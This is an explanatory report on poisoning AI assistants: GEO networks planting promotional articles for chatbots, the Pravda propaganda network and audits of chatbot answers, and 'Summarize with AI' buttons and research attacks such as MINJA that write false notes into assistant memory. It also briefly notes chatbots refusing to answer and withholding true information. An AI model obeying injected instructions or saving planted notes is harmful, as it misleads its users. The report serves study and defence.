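Other recent defences are meant to assess each page before the model relies on it. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) has the assistant sort search results into pages it can use as evidence, pages to use only as a fallback, and pages to ignore. *GEO-Flag* (2026) offers a detector for pages optimised for AI search, along with 3,200 examples for testing it. Such a detector can't settle whether a page is deceptive, because honest firms may optimise their pages for AI search too.

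### One network and its 466,357 articles

The experiments show what planted text can do, but not how much of it exists. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured one commercial network. They paid a GEO firm to publish two articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts posted them. They then searched for the other brands those accounts promoted, found more accounts promoting the same brands, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it showed signs of coordination, such as promoting several clients or copying another account's headlines.

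This led to 3,755 accounts on three Chinese content platforms. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. The median account on Bilibili, one of the platforms, had nine followers. Hardly anyone was reading the articles there, so the network must depend on search engines and assistants to find them. Among the network's main accounts, ranked product lists grew from 16% of the promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search.

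The researchers then asked nine Chinese and American assistants the kind of shopping questions that the articles answer. At least 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited came from the network's accounts. The figure rises to 20% if every page that named the relevant client is counted, though some of those pages are genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, relied on the network most, largely through Baidu's own publishing platform. In two of three attempts, it ranked road bikes using a slogan about "one king and four queens" that the network had spread for a client. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

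In a separate set of questions, answers named the network's client 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68% of the time. This doesn't show that the articles got the clients named, even though 52% looks high for little-known brands. Clients that published more articles were not named more often, and some clients also have genuine coverage. Of 25 answers about a stock-tipping client, 19 mentioned that regulators had penalised it.

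The count of accounts is also uncertain. When a person checked 72 accounts, the method had correctly identified 60 of the 65 that belonged to the network, but it had also accepted five of the seven that didn't. Seven is too few to estimate how many accounts in the total were wrongly included.

### The campaign and the fines

China had no specific rules for GEO when the programme aired. But GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, explains in its briefing *Regulating AI Marketing in China* that CCTV's annual programme has often preceded a crackdown. On April 30, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a four-month campaign against abuses of AI, including "AI data poisoning".

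网信中国's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), the regulator's own statement from July, gives the results of the first phase. Officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They also removed over 6 million items of content, acted against more than 26,000 accounts and took down nine open datasets. These totals cover every kind of AI abuse in the campaign, including unregistered models and missing labels on AI-generated content. The regulator did not say how many cases involved poisoning, so we can't tell from these figures whether the campaign reduced it.

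Some of the measures companies took would not have affected the Apollo-9 test, because the wristband articles reached the chatbots through search, two hours after publication, and not through training data. DeepSeek, for example, added software to detect anomalies while it collects and prepares data. China's rules have a similar gap. Regulations from 2023 require AI providers to use lawfully obtained training data and to make it more truthful and accurate. A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, adds security requirements for training data. A company's chatbot could have recommended the wristband even if all its training data had been accurate and secure. In September, though, a bulletin from the campaign's second phase named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning.

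Local regulators have meanwhile used ordinary competition law against GEO firms. According to IT Home's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”* (2026), the market regulator in Shenzhen fined a small GEO firm 50,000 yuan in a case made public in October. The firm had tested what kinds of content chatbots tend to cite, invented industry ratings of that kind, and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator treated this as false publicity under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. In June, a district regulator in Beijing reported fining another GEO firm the same amount for inventing figures about itself, including a 49% market share.

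Neither fine is likely to deter anyone, because two clients on the most expensive three-month plan that the China Media Project describes would together pay more than 50,000 yuan.

A court in Wuxi ordered an even smaller payment in a case reported in CCTV's *警惕套路！利用AI批量生成软文“搭车”引流被判侵权* (2026). A software company had used AI to write tens of thousands of articles reviewing its competitors' products. People who searched for a competitor found these articles on the company's own website, next to its own software. The court found unfair competition and said the company had caused "data pollution". It awarded the competitor 3,000 yuan, less than the price of the cheapest GEO subscription. The case concerned ordinary search results, not chatbot answers, but China's Supreme People's Court has published it as a model case, so other courts may follow its reasoning.

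### Where optimization ends

*厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, 2026), an analysis by two competition law specialists at Nankai University, looks at harder cases than invented ratings. It argues that a company is free to publish true, verifiable information about itself in the hope that chatbots will pick it up, and that neither publishing it many times nor getting recommended as a result is illegal in itself.

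Articles are harder to judge when every statement in them is accurate but the overall impression is misleading. Suppose a maker of blood pressure monitors pays for 300 articles about its accurate sensors, none of which mentions that the cuff often breaks. A chatbot that finds these articles may answer that reviewers agree the monitor is excellent. Chen and Zhu think the law should consider whether the campaign as a whole is deceptive, but they acknowledge that it is unsettled how a regulator would judge this.

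Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor interviewed by Beijing Youth Daily, prefers the simpler test of whether the content contains anything untrue. This test is easier to enforce, and companies would know in advance what they may publish. It would also clear the maker of the blood pressure monitor.

Another way to decide is by labelling. China's Advertising Law requires advertisements to be identifiable as such, and Tang and colleagues interpret this to mean that an unlabelled paid article is covert advertising even if every word is accurate. The 300 articles would then be illegal because they hide who paid for them, and nobody would have to decide how misleading they are. But a label helps a shopper only if the chatbot passes it on, and a chatbot that blends ten sources into one paragraph could easily leave it out.

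### Proving that an article changed an answer

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. When Tang and colleagues asked an assistant the same question three times, the three answers agreed on whether to name the client in only 71% of cases. A single screenshot is therefore weak evidence, whether a regulator uses it to show a bad answer or a GEO firm uses it to show a good one.

According to Chen and Zhu, how much this matters depends on the charge. To prove false publicity, the charge in the Shenzhen case, a regulator needs to show that the firm published invented ratings or similar claims. It doesn't necessarily have to show that a chatbot repeated them or that a customer believed them, though either could affect the size of the penalty.

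A charge of interfering with an AI service is much harder to prove, because the regulator has to show what the firm did technically and what effect it had. Chen and Zhu point out that a service that cites false information hasn't necessarily malfunctioned in the legal sense. By their reasoning, the Beijing regulator's reported claim that the false figures had disrupted the normal operation of AI search products would need a good deal of evidence. Chen and Zhu suggest combining repeated tests over time with citation records and logs of what the firm posted and when.

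Even a large number of tests can mislead. In one part of the study by Tang and colleagues, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that mentioned it, and only 15% of the time otherwise. But a well-known brand appears on more pages and is also more likely to get a recommendation, so the gap could exist without any effect from the planted articles. The quantity that an investigator needs is

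$$P(\text{brand named} \mid \text{sources with the article}) - P(\text{brand named} \mid \text{same sources without it})$$

To measure a suspicious article's effect on an answer, someone has to remove it from the texts the assistant retrieved and have the model answer again many times. Researchers can do this with their own systems. For a commercial assistant, only the provider has the complete list of retrieved texts and the exact version of the model, and it may not have kept either. Removing one article may also show no effect if forty copies of it remain, so the investigator would have to find the whole campaign first.

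### Client, agency, platform and AI provider

According to Beijing Youth Daily, the brand can blame the GEO firm, the firm can say it only optimised content, and the AI platform can say it only collected what was on the web.

Chen and Zhu would divide responsibility by what each party knew, controlled and gained. A client that orders false ratings, or knows about them and lets them continue, should usually bear the main responsibility. An agency is itself liable if it invents the claims or knowingly helps to spread them. A content platform must meet its existing duties to manage and remove illegal material. An AI provider shouldn't be liable for every false page its assistant cites, but it can't escape all responsibility by calling its technology neutral. It has legal duties over its training data and any illegal content it discovers. Chen and Zhu would let the screening of search sources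 develop according to risk, with stricter checks in fields such as medicine and finance.

This division seems sensible when one client hires one agency. It is harder to apply when 188 accounts promote the same bicycle, as Tang and colleagues found, and the client may not know how its agency distributes articles. Chen and Zhu's most practical proposal is that every party keep records. If clients and agencies logged where and when they posted each article, an investigator could at least connect the 188 accounts to whoever paid for them, although a dishonest agency would have reason to falsify its log or keep none.

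Cleaning up also takes more than deleting the original article. In the network that Tang and colleagues studied, paired accounts typically copied each other's headlines across platforms within about half an hour, and most of the assistants reached the network mainly through copies on other sites. Chen and Zhu therefore propose that the offender contact those sites and that the clean-up be judged by repeated tests. They don't expect the false claim to disappear from every answer.

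### Business after the broadcast

The trade was still operating in June, three months after the broadcast, and Beijing Youth Daily reported that the exposure had brought it to more people's attention. GEO firms had changed their language, though. They had previously offered to influence a chatbot's answers, but now sold "source management" or promised to improve how accurately models understood a brand. At the end of September, Yicai's *起底GEO黑灰产业链* (2026) still described deceptive GEO as rampant.

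Tang and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. The number of main Bilibili accounts publishing promotional articles each month did not fall after the broadcast, but the headlines changed. Ranked lists, which CCTV had used as its example, fell from 50% of promotional articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while headlines phrased as a buyer's question became more common.

The bicycle campaign kept using rankings in its articles until the end of August, then dropped most of them within days. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained the client's "real" standing. The switch came at about the time of the regulator's September bulletin and may have been an attempt to avoid attention, though Tang and colleagues caution that clients could have started asking for something different.

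They also asked the assistants to recommend a good GEO firm. In 21 of 25 answers, the assistants named at least one firm that the network advertises.

### Who decides which sources are clean

The China Media Project accepts that fake products can hurt consumers, but argues that official talk of "AI poisoning" also serves the Communist Party's control of information. Four days before the broadcast, Miao Wei, a senior political adviser, warned in the party's main newspaper about "model poisoning" and "value infiltration", the latter a phrase associated with hostile Western influence. The previous December, the Ministry of State Security had warned about AI models biased towards Western perspectives. Chinese officials have long described unwelcome speech as contamination that the state must clean up. The group sees the political bias that the state requires in Chinese models as a more insidious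 manipulation than the one CCTV exposed.

Xiao's article in Hunan Daily gives some support to this reading. It begins with tourists and investors whom chatbots misled, but it later treats the manipulation of political opinion as a deeper harm of the same kind. Its example is a Japanese government model, which it accuses of leaving out Japan's wars in China. Xiao's remedy is for official media to supply authoritative material in such volume that it dilutes and covers the false articles. That would be GEO too, with a different client. (The pro-Russian Pravda network shows that states can also use this method for propaganda.)

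Critics worry most about a defence that ranks sources by official status. According to an advertising industry official quoted by Beijing Youth Daily, DeepSeek already gives the most weight to government websites, central state media, reports from authoritative institutions and brands' registered sites. Licensed local and trade media come next, and accounts without a news licence are treated as high-risk. Some journalists and academics want the regulator to go further and issue a whitelist of sources that every model should prioritise. State media also have a commercial interest in this. A manager at People's Daily Online told Beijing Youth Daily that the scandal was good news for the media, because AI companies would now value reliable sources.

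A whitelist would probably have kept the Apollo-9 out of chatbots' answers if the articles had appeared only on unlicensed accounts. It would be less effective against a client with money. GEO firms already pay to place articles on trade and local news sites because models give those sites more weight. A whitelist would also push down posts by a blogger who reports that a real wristband burns people's skin, or by a resident who contradicts a local government's account of a flood. Someone who reads only the chatbot's answer couldn't tell that these posts were missing.

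Tang and colleagues propose filtering by how accounts behave instead. Platforms would look for accounts that promote several unrelated clients, copy each other's headlines and post about the same brand on the same day. Assistants would count a cluster of such articles as one source, however many there were. This doesn't require anyone to rank publishers by their political standing. But such a system could flag residents who all post about the same flood on the same day as coordinated, so it would matter a great deal who could check its decisions.

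## The Pravda network and chatbots' answers on politics

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. Hardly anyone reads them, so researchers suspect that their operators are publishing for web crawlers and chatbots.

Many of the basic facts about the network come from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. About 70 of the network's sites target Europe, in languages including Irish and Finnish. Another 40 or so are Russian-language sites named after places in Ukraine, and the rest cover other continents or themes such as NATO. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials, much of it machine-translated. NewsGuard found 207 provably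 false claims on them, including one about secret American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine.

The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles a year and thought the true figure was probably higher. Yet one of the English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

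### Evidence of intent

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to Tigerweb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project inferred from the network's huge output and lack of readers that Tigerweb is trying to influence AI, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (an LLM is a large language model). NewsGuard says it has "confirmed" this aim, but its main evidence is a test of chatbots' answers, which can't show why anyone published the articles.

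NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025, he told a meeting there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread some of his stories, but NewsGuard does not report that he helps run it.

The evidence of intent is better for a different Russian operation. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's *РФ масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, the documents contain plans for imitation Wikipedias and fake think tanks meant to influence search engines and chatbots. The plan for Germany alone called for about 200,000 web pages.

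The Pravda network's behaviour could be an attempt to flood Google rather than to influence chatbots. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, traces the network to 2014, long before chatbots could search the web. Viginum found that its operators use standard techniques for raising pages in search results. The network may also publish so much to impress its funders. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

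### How often chatbots repeat the claims

NewsGuard took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each one to ten chatbots in three ways. One wording was neutral, another assumed that the claim was true, and a third was meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. The 34% includes answers that repeated the claim and added only a call for caution.

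Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's false articles, and some of those 56 answers refuted the claim. Since the sites only copy material from other sources, chatbots could have picked up many of the claims elsewhere.

A month later, Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, four times in each of two cities, and 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Links to the Pravda network appeared in 8% of the answers, but only four answers used such a link to support a false claim. Gemini gave two thirds of the false answers, while nearly all the links were in Copilot's answers, so it is hard to blame the network for most of the errors.

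Later audits chose their questions differently. Maristany de las Casas's *Talking points* (2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked about five broad topics, such as peace talks and refugees, and counted citations of sources attributed to the Russian state. NPR, working with NewsGuard, used recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The British think tank Demos looked at claims by a sanctioned Russian group, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). GDI, which assesses disinformation risk, chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The largest audit, summarised in Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), used software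 to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

| Audit | Questions | Chatbots or models | Answers | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 45 | 10 | 450 | Repeats a false claim | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 | 4 | 416 | Supports a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15, in five languages | 4 | 300 | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
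| NPR, July 2026 | 30 | 6 | 180 | Fails to refute a false claim clearly | About 25% |
| Demos, July 2026 | – | 5 | 3,000 | Supports or strengthens a claim | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | – | 2 | 256 | Repeats a contested or false claim | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 | 5 | Nearly 90,000 | Agrees with a propaganda narrative | Under 10% |

### Why the results differ

The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted questions and 24% of answers to demands for evidence supporting a pro-Russian view. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, which is easier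 to answer with "no". They also ran their test after NewsGuard had published its refutation, so the chatbots had a better source to find.

The audits also use different definitions of failure. GDI's 70% includes answers that named the Russian source and warned that nobody had confirmed the claim. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in about 34% of all its answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 20%. Maristany de las Casas gives Gemini credit for refusing to answer some of the slanted questions in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, whereas NewsGuard's monthly audits include refusals in the "fail rate".

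Those monthly audits cover false claims in the news generally, and their results vary a lot. Chatbots repeated 20% of the claims in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and 35% a month later. The rate had been 18% in August 2024, so headlines reported that it had doubled. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to chatbots that refuse less often and now search the web. That is plausible, but comparing two single months gives weak evidence of a trend when the rate can move 15 points in one month.

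Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide to ordinary use, because it is based on far more questions and the rate fell further when the questions did not come from propaganda. No outside researcher knows how often real users ask about obscure Russian claims. Only NPR's audit compared chatbots with the first page of ordinary search results. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did worse than both.

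### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. None of their three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced a link to the network. All 34 links came in answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced links on all kinds of topics, and that the chatbots instead used the only pages they could find.

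But planted articles work best where they have little competition, as the Apollo-9 wristband showed. A data void could therefore be what lets grooming succeed, and an analysis in Riddle, an online journal about Russia, concludes that the two sets of findings don't contradict each other. Inventing an event also creates a void, because reliable media have no reason to report something that didn't happen. In its test, GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. In some answers Mistral stated as fact that it had, and in at least one it found no evidence for this. Russian state media had reported the capture, but GDI says it never took place.

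Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps but doubt that this one does, because its sites copy pro-Kremlin material on every subject, including those Western media have covered. This is a reasonable argument about the operators' intentions, but users can get the same false answers whatever the operators intended.

### Training or live search

Dates can sometimes show how a claim reached a chatbot. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit said that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, and cited a Pravda article of February 20, 2025. NewsGuard published its results two weeks later, on March 6. No developer could have trained a model on that article and released it in that time, so the chatbot must have found the article through live search.

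Older claims could have reached a chatbot through training or through web search. The simplest test is to turn off web search and ask again. The Estonian Language Institute has tested dozens of models on Russian narratives without search, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Such a test shows what a model learned in training but not the source, since the same claim could come from RT or from a newspaper that quoted a Russian minister.

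Propaganda can influence models' output through their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies in which government control of the media had this effect. For example, models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models were better at completing distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, a sign that they had memorised the phrases. These studies concern countries where the state controls much of what people publish in the local language. The Pravda network has no such control, though its articles may face little competition in smaller languages. The audits by NPR and by Alyukov and colleagues used only English, so they could not have detected an effect in those languages.

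Graf and colleagues showed with planted comments that plainly written claims can get through developers' filters, so it remains possible that the Pravda network influences chatbots through their training data. To measure that influence, a developer would have to train two models, one with the network's pages and one without. Searching the training data for the network's domains would be an easier first step, but the companies behind the main chatbots don't let outsiders do that.

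### Links from Wikipedia

The network's material can also reach chatbots through sites that developers trust. DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to its sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and 133 were in English. Many served as sources for biographies or chronologies of the war.

A developer who removed every Pravda site from the training data would still keep the sentences that Wikipedia editors based on Pravda articles. Developers also tend to give Wikipedia more weight in training than its size would suggest. It supplied about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens collected for OpenAI's GPT-3, or 0.6%, but 3% of the text the model trained on. An assistant with live search may also read the Wikipedia page and treat Pravda's claim as well sourced.

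The links are only a possible route, because DFRLab did not check how many of the sentences were false or whether they had changed any model's answers. Ukrainian editors used some of the links to document Russian losses. When a reference points to an otherwise accurate article, the main harm may be that it makes a propaganda site look respectable.

### Lawful articles from abroad

Tigerweb publishes articles on its own websites, and crawlers copy them, so there is no intrusion to prosecute. Its owner lives beyond the reach of European and American courts.

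The articles are often lawful too. Democracies punish some kinds of falsehood, such as fraud and defamation, but rarely false statements about politics in general. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that people have a right to receive foreign political propaganda by post. Some misleading articles are literally true. If Russia's defence ministry announces that its troops have captured Volnoye, a website can accurately report the announcement even if the troops are nowhere near the village.

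Governments have therefore turned to sanctions. In July 2025, the Council of the EU (2025) sanctioned Tigerweb, its owner Yevgeny Shevchenko and the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The sanctions freeze assets, ban travel and forbid Europeans to provide funds, but they don't remove any pages from the web. A year later, Demos found models still using the foundation's claims. The EU has gone further with RT and Sputnik, another state outlet, by banning the distribution of their content. Maristany de las Casas wants the European Commission to explain how the ban applies to a chatbot that cites them. Under a strict reading, the ban would stop a chatbot from showing a historian or a voter what the Russian government is telling people, even with a clear warning.

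The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from lawful content. In October 2025, Maristany de las Casas expected ChatGPT to come under these duties soon. A company that faces large fines for a vaguely defined risk may decide that refusing to answer is safest. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's "malicious" questions included a request for examples of Ukraine forcibly taking men off the street for military service. Western newspapers have reported such cases, so a chatbot that refuses to answer withholds true information along with the propaganda.

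### Ratings and blocklists

AI companies can also act without any law, for example by using ratings of news sources. NewsGuard, which sells its data to AI companies, gives the Pravda network 7.5 points out of 100.

In NewsGuard's own experiment, adding two of its datasets to a model "completely eliminated" false answers about a set of known Russian claims. The result is little evidence that the datasets would work on claims NewsGuard has not yet catalogued, and the company has a commercial interest in it. Relying on its ratings also gives a private company influence over which outlets reach millions of people. American conservatives have long accused NewsGuard of political bias, which it denies.

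Blocking the sites is simple, but new domains keep appearing and the original sources remain online. When GDI had Claude ignore 191 sites, the sites almost disappeared from its search results, but its answers agreed with the disputed claims about as often as before (10 and 13 times out of 34). The sample was too small to rule out an effect. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible reason. They asked trained coders to label 2,183 search results in nine languages, and found that a blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda because mainstream sites carried it too.

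Software could instead judge each page by its content, but a filter built on a smaller language model could remove articles that refute propaganda claims. The smaller models that Tonneau and colleagues tested often mistook a page about a propaganda claim for one that endorsed it.

Some developers also filter the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers removed the Pravda domains and filtered Russian-language text by topic. The topic filter affects much more than the Pravda network, and it could remove independent Russian journalism on the same subjects.

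Publishing reliable information where it is missing doesn't restrict anyone's speech. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots make more errors when reliable sources are scarce, and that fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve their answers. Fact-checkers wouldn't have to answer 3.6 million articles a year one by one, since NewsGuard found only 207 distinct false claims in the network's first three years. But they would have to be quick, because a chatbot with live search can repeat a new claim within days.

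## "Summarize with AI" buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites now put a "Summarize with AI" button beside their articles. It opens the visitor's own assistant, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, with a request for a summary already typed in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some of these requests also include an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source.

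Microsoft's security researchers found the requests by checking links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. (The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mistakenly puts the number of companies at over 50.) All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts put an entire sales pitch into the assistant's memory. Free tools, advertised as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", make such buttons easy to add.

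The articles about the Apollo-9 wristband could mislead anyone who asked about it. A button affects only the people who click it, but the effect can last until they delete what the assistant saved.

### From the click to the recommendation

An assistant usually keeps its notes about the user in a database outside the model, so saving one doesn't change the model's parameters. In some products the assistant saves the notes itself, and in others a separate program selects what to keep from the conversation. In later conversations, software copies notes into the text that the model reads along with the new question. ChatGPT includes all of them, according to *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026). Other systems pick the notes most similar to the question, or use a second model to choose.

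Suppose the owner of a small firm clicks the button under an article about invoicing. The link opens the assistant in the owner's account and fills in the request. According to *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), a blog post by the security firm Security Arsenal, some assistants then send the request automatically, while others wait for the user to press enter. The assistant summarises the article and saves a note that the website is a trusted source on invoicing.

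Three weeks later, the owner, who has probably forgotten the click, asks which invoicing software to buy. The memory system retrieves the note, and the model treats it as the owner's preference. The model then recommends the company's product, or relies on the company's blog to compare the alternatives.

The attempt can fail at any of these steps. The owner might read the request before sending it, or have memory switched off. The assistant might write the summary and ignore the rest. Even if it saves the note, the memory system might not retrieve it when it is relevant, or the model might read it and still recommend a better product.

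### What Microsoft observed

Microsoft found attempts to write to assistants' memory but did not measure how often they worked. Its one demonstration used a fictional website whose button, in the screenshot The Decoder describes, opened the AI search engine Perplexity. After the click, the assistant's memories included the website as a trusted source. The demonstration did not test whether this changed a recommendation. Microsoft's story about a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier is hypothetical.

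The report gives no figures for how many people clicked the real buttons or how many notes the assistants saved. According to the report, effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count of companies is also a poor measure of how common the practice is, because it includes only links found in emails.

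Reflectiz, which sells software that detects these buttons, reported in *AI Recommendation Poisoning* that they were still in use in August. It found one on the blog of a company that sells tools for managing users' consent. Another was on pages where a web security firm compared itself with competitors and invited readers to ask an AI instead of taking the firm's word. That button sent the assistant a request to use only the firm's own page and to save the firm as a trusted source. Reflectiz doesn't report any measurements of the effect either.

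### Injection or poisoning?

The button delivers a prompt injection, but the note it leaves in the assistant's memory acts like poisoned data, because it changes later answers without any further action by the company. NIST's narrower definition of poisoning would exclude this case.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that security teams use as a common vocabulary, has separate entries for the two parts of this attack. Microsoft classifies the buttons as "LLM Prompt Injection" because of how the instruction gets in, and as "Memory" because of how it persists. "Memory" is a subdivision of "AI Agent Context Poisoning", which also covers instructions that persist within a single long conversation. Poisoned training data and documents planted for retrieval have their own entries.

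The split is useful because blocking the links prevents new notes but leaves the old ones in place. The catalogue's July 2026 edition grades the memory technique as "Demonstrated" rather than the higher grade, "Realized", which seems fair given Microsoft's evidence.

Most prompt injections arrive in a document or web page, where a well-designed assistant can treat them with suspicion. These buttons instead deliver the instruction as the user's own message. Reflectiz points out that defences which inspect retrieved web pages therefore miss it.

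### Poisoning a memory that many people share

Researchers had been poisoning agents' memories well before Microsoft's report. An early attack, AgentPoison, required direct write access to the memory store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user without that access poisons the memory just by asking questions.

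MINJA targets agents that save past questions and solutions and reuse them as examples for all users. For example, an attacker might ask a hospital agent that looks up patient records about patient A, and add a plausible remark that A's data has moved to patient B's record. The agent answers from B's record and saves the exchange. The attacker repeats the question with a shorter remark each time, until the saved exchanges look ordinary. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent finds these examples and may return patient B's data.

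The original experiments got poisoned records into memory over 95% of the time, and the final attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack under more realistic conditions. It succeeded 62% of the time on the small model GPT-4o-mini when the memory started empty, but less than 7% of the time when the memory started with six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. The genuine records resembled the doctor's question more closely, so the agent retrieved them instead.

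When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, success rose again to 38%. The test used only one pair of patients, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the result fits the pattern from search results, where planted text works best when it has little competition.

### Poisoning one person's assistant

The experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues resemble the buttons more closely because they involve an assistant's notes about its own user. The researchers hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings, gave each document to an assistant, and checked whether it saved a false note. In a separate test, they placed false notes among genuine ones and started new conversations to see whether the false ones changed the assistant's behaviour. The table gives percentages for notes about opinions and preferences. The last two columns count only conversations in which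 the model's input included the note.

| Model | Saved the false note | Used it on a related topic | Used it on an unrelated topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 42 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 54 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 69 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 83 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 85 | 6 |

To influence an answer, a note has to get through three stages:

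$$P(\text{influence}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

For GPT-5.5 and a related topic, this is about 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or 50%. The researchers' own combined estimates range from 41% to 74% across the six models for related topics, and don't exceed 1% for unrelated ones. The low rate for unrelated topics does little to reduce the risk from the buttons, since a company that sells invoicing software only needs to influence conversations about invoicing.

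The high rates in the first column depended on wording that another AI had refined over many rounds. A simpler attack, which put the instruction in a fake user review, got GPT-5.5 to save the note only 4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never, but DeepSeek 79% of the time. The wording on companies' buttons is also simple, but it reaches the assistant as a message from the user, which the assistant has more reason to obey than a stranger's review. Neither set of figures therefore shows how often the buttons work.

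The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the experiments, so the result shows that the real products were vulnerable but doesn't give a typical success rate.

### Memory after weeks of ordinary use

A real assistant accumulates notes on many other subjects. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a history of about 50 ordinary conversations, planted one malicious instruction in something it read, and had it carry on with other tasks. They repeated this with five memory systems. The agent followed the instruction in 0% to 5.3% of later tasks, depending on the system. But with the system that had the 5.3% rate, it did so at least once in 45% of runs.

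The history made a large difference. The memory system Letta had been the most vulnerable in similar tests without the history, but when the history was included, the agent using Letta never followed the instruction. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing notes affected which new information Letta kept.

An assistant's design also matters, because the features that help it remember its user make it easier to poison. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two open agents running on the same model. OpenClaw saved 34% of the malicious instructions and later acted on 17% of those it had saved. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory automatically at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks things up only when it decides to search.

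### Showing, recording and asking

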